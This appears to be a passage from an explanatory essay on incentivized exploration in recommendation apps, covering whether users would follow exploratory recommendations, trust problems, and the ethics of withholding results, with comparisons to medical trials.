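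People's uncertainty about their position can be fairly small. With a million users, roughly 500 places either way is enough. But each person must also think that every option has a reasonable chance of being best and that rewards change only slowly. The guarantee is only approximate, and it is weakest for options the algorithm rarely recommends.

### Would people follow the recommendations?

All this work uses mathematics or simulations, so it doesn't show how real people would respond. Waze does explore through its recommendations, but that doesn't show that drivers would still follow them if they understood this. In the bean experiment described earlier, students did try bad beans after reading that they were good, but they believed the advice came from a successful player, not from someone who might be using them to gather information.

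Laboratory experiments on a related problem, published in 2022 by Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego, give the theory some support. One participant committed to a rule for what to tell another. People responded to these commitments broadly as the theory predicts, but some revealed too much when the other person could verify the information and too little when the other person couldn't.

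Trust may be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. When an app recommends an unpopular restaurant, users can't tell whether the app is exploring or the restaurant has paid for the recommendation. Immorlica and colleagues also suggest that people may dislike that the app could single them out for exploration. Showing real reviews helps users see what a recommendation is based on, but they still have to trust that the app chose in advance which reviews to show.

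### Is it right to withhold results?

When option 1 has yielded 0.8 and the app sends someone to option 2, that person foreseeably loses 0.35 on average, and the app hides the result that would have stopped them. *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Hörner, acknowledges that such systems can benefit users as a group while asking more of some of them.

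Mansour and colleagues reply that the arrangement is fair because nobody expects to do worse than they would by ignoring the app. That holds in the example, where the second visitor expects 0.5 either way. But she would expect 0.625 if the app told her everything, so the reply is convincing only if she has no right to the information.

They also compare the app to a medical trial. Patients must give informed consent, but as far as Mansour and colleagues know, researchers don't have to tell them the results so far, and doing so could bias the trial. The comparison works better if the app's users know that they may be taking part in an experiment. The theory already assumes that users know the app's rule, so it gives a company no reason to hide that the app explores.

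Full disclosure can also do harm. Kremer and colleagues describe a court order that made the Israeli government publish the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The differences in results were far from statistically significant, but most parents decided to have the operation abroad, and these transplants almost stopped in Israel.

A stronger argument for withholding results is that people might agree to it in advance. In the example, anyone who joins a line of 100 without knowing their place expects about 0.04 more from recommendations than from full disclosure. This is a good reason to accept the rule for restaurants, where the worst outcome is a bad dinner, but a much weaker one when a trial could cause serious harm.
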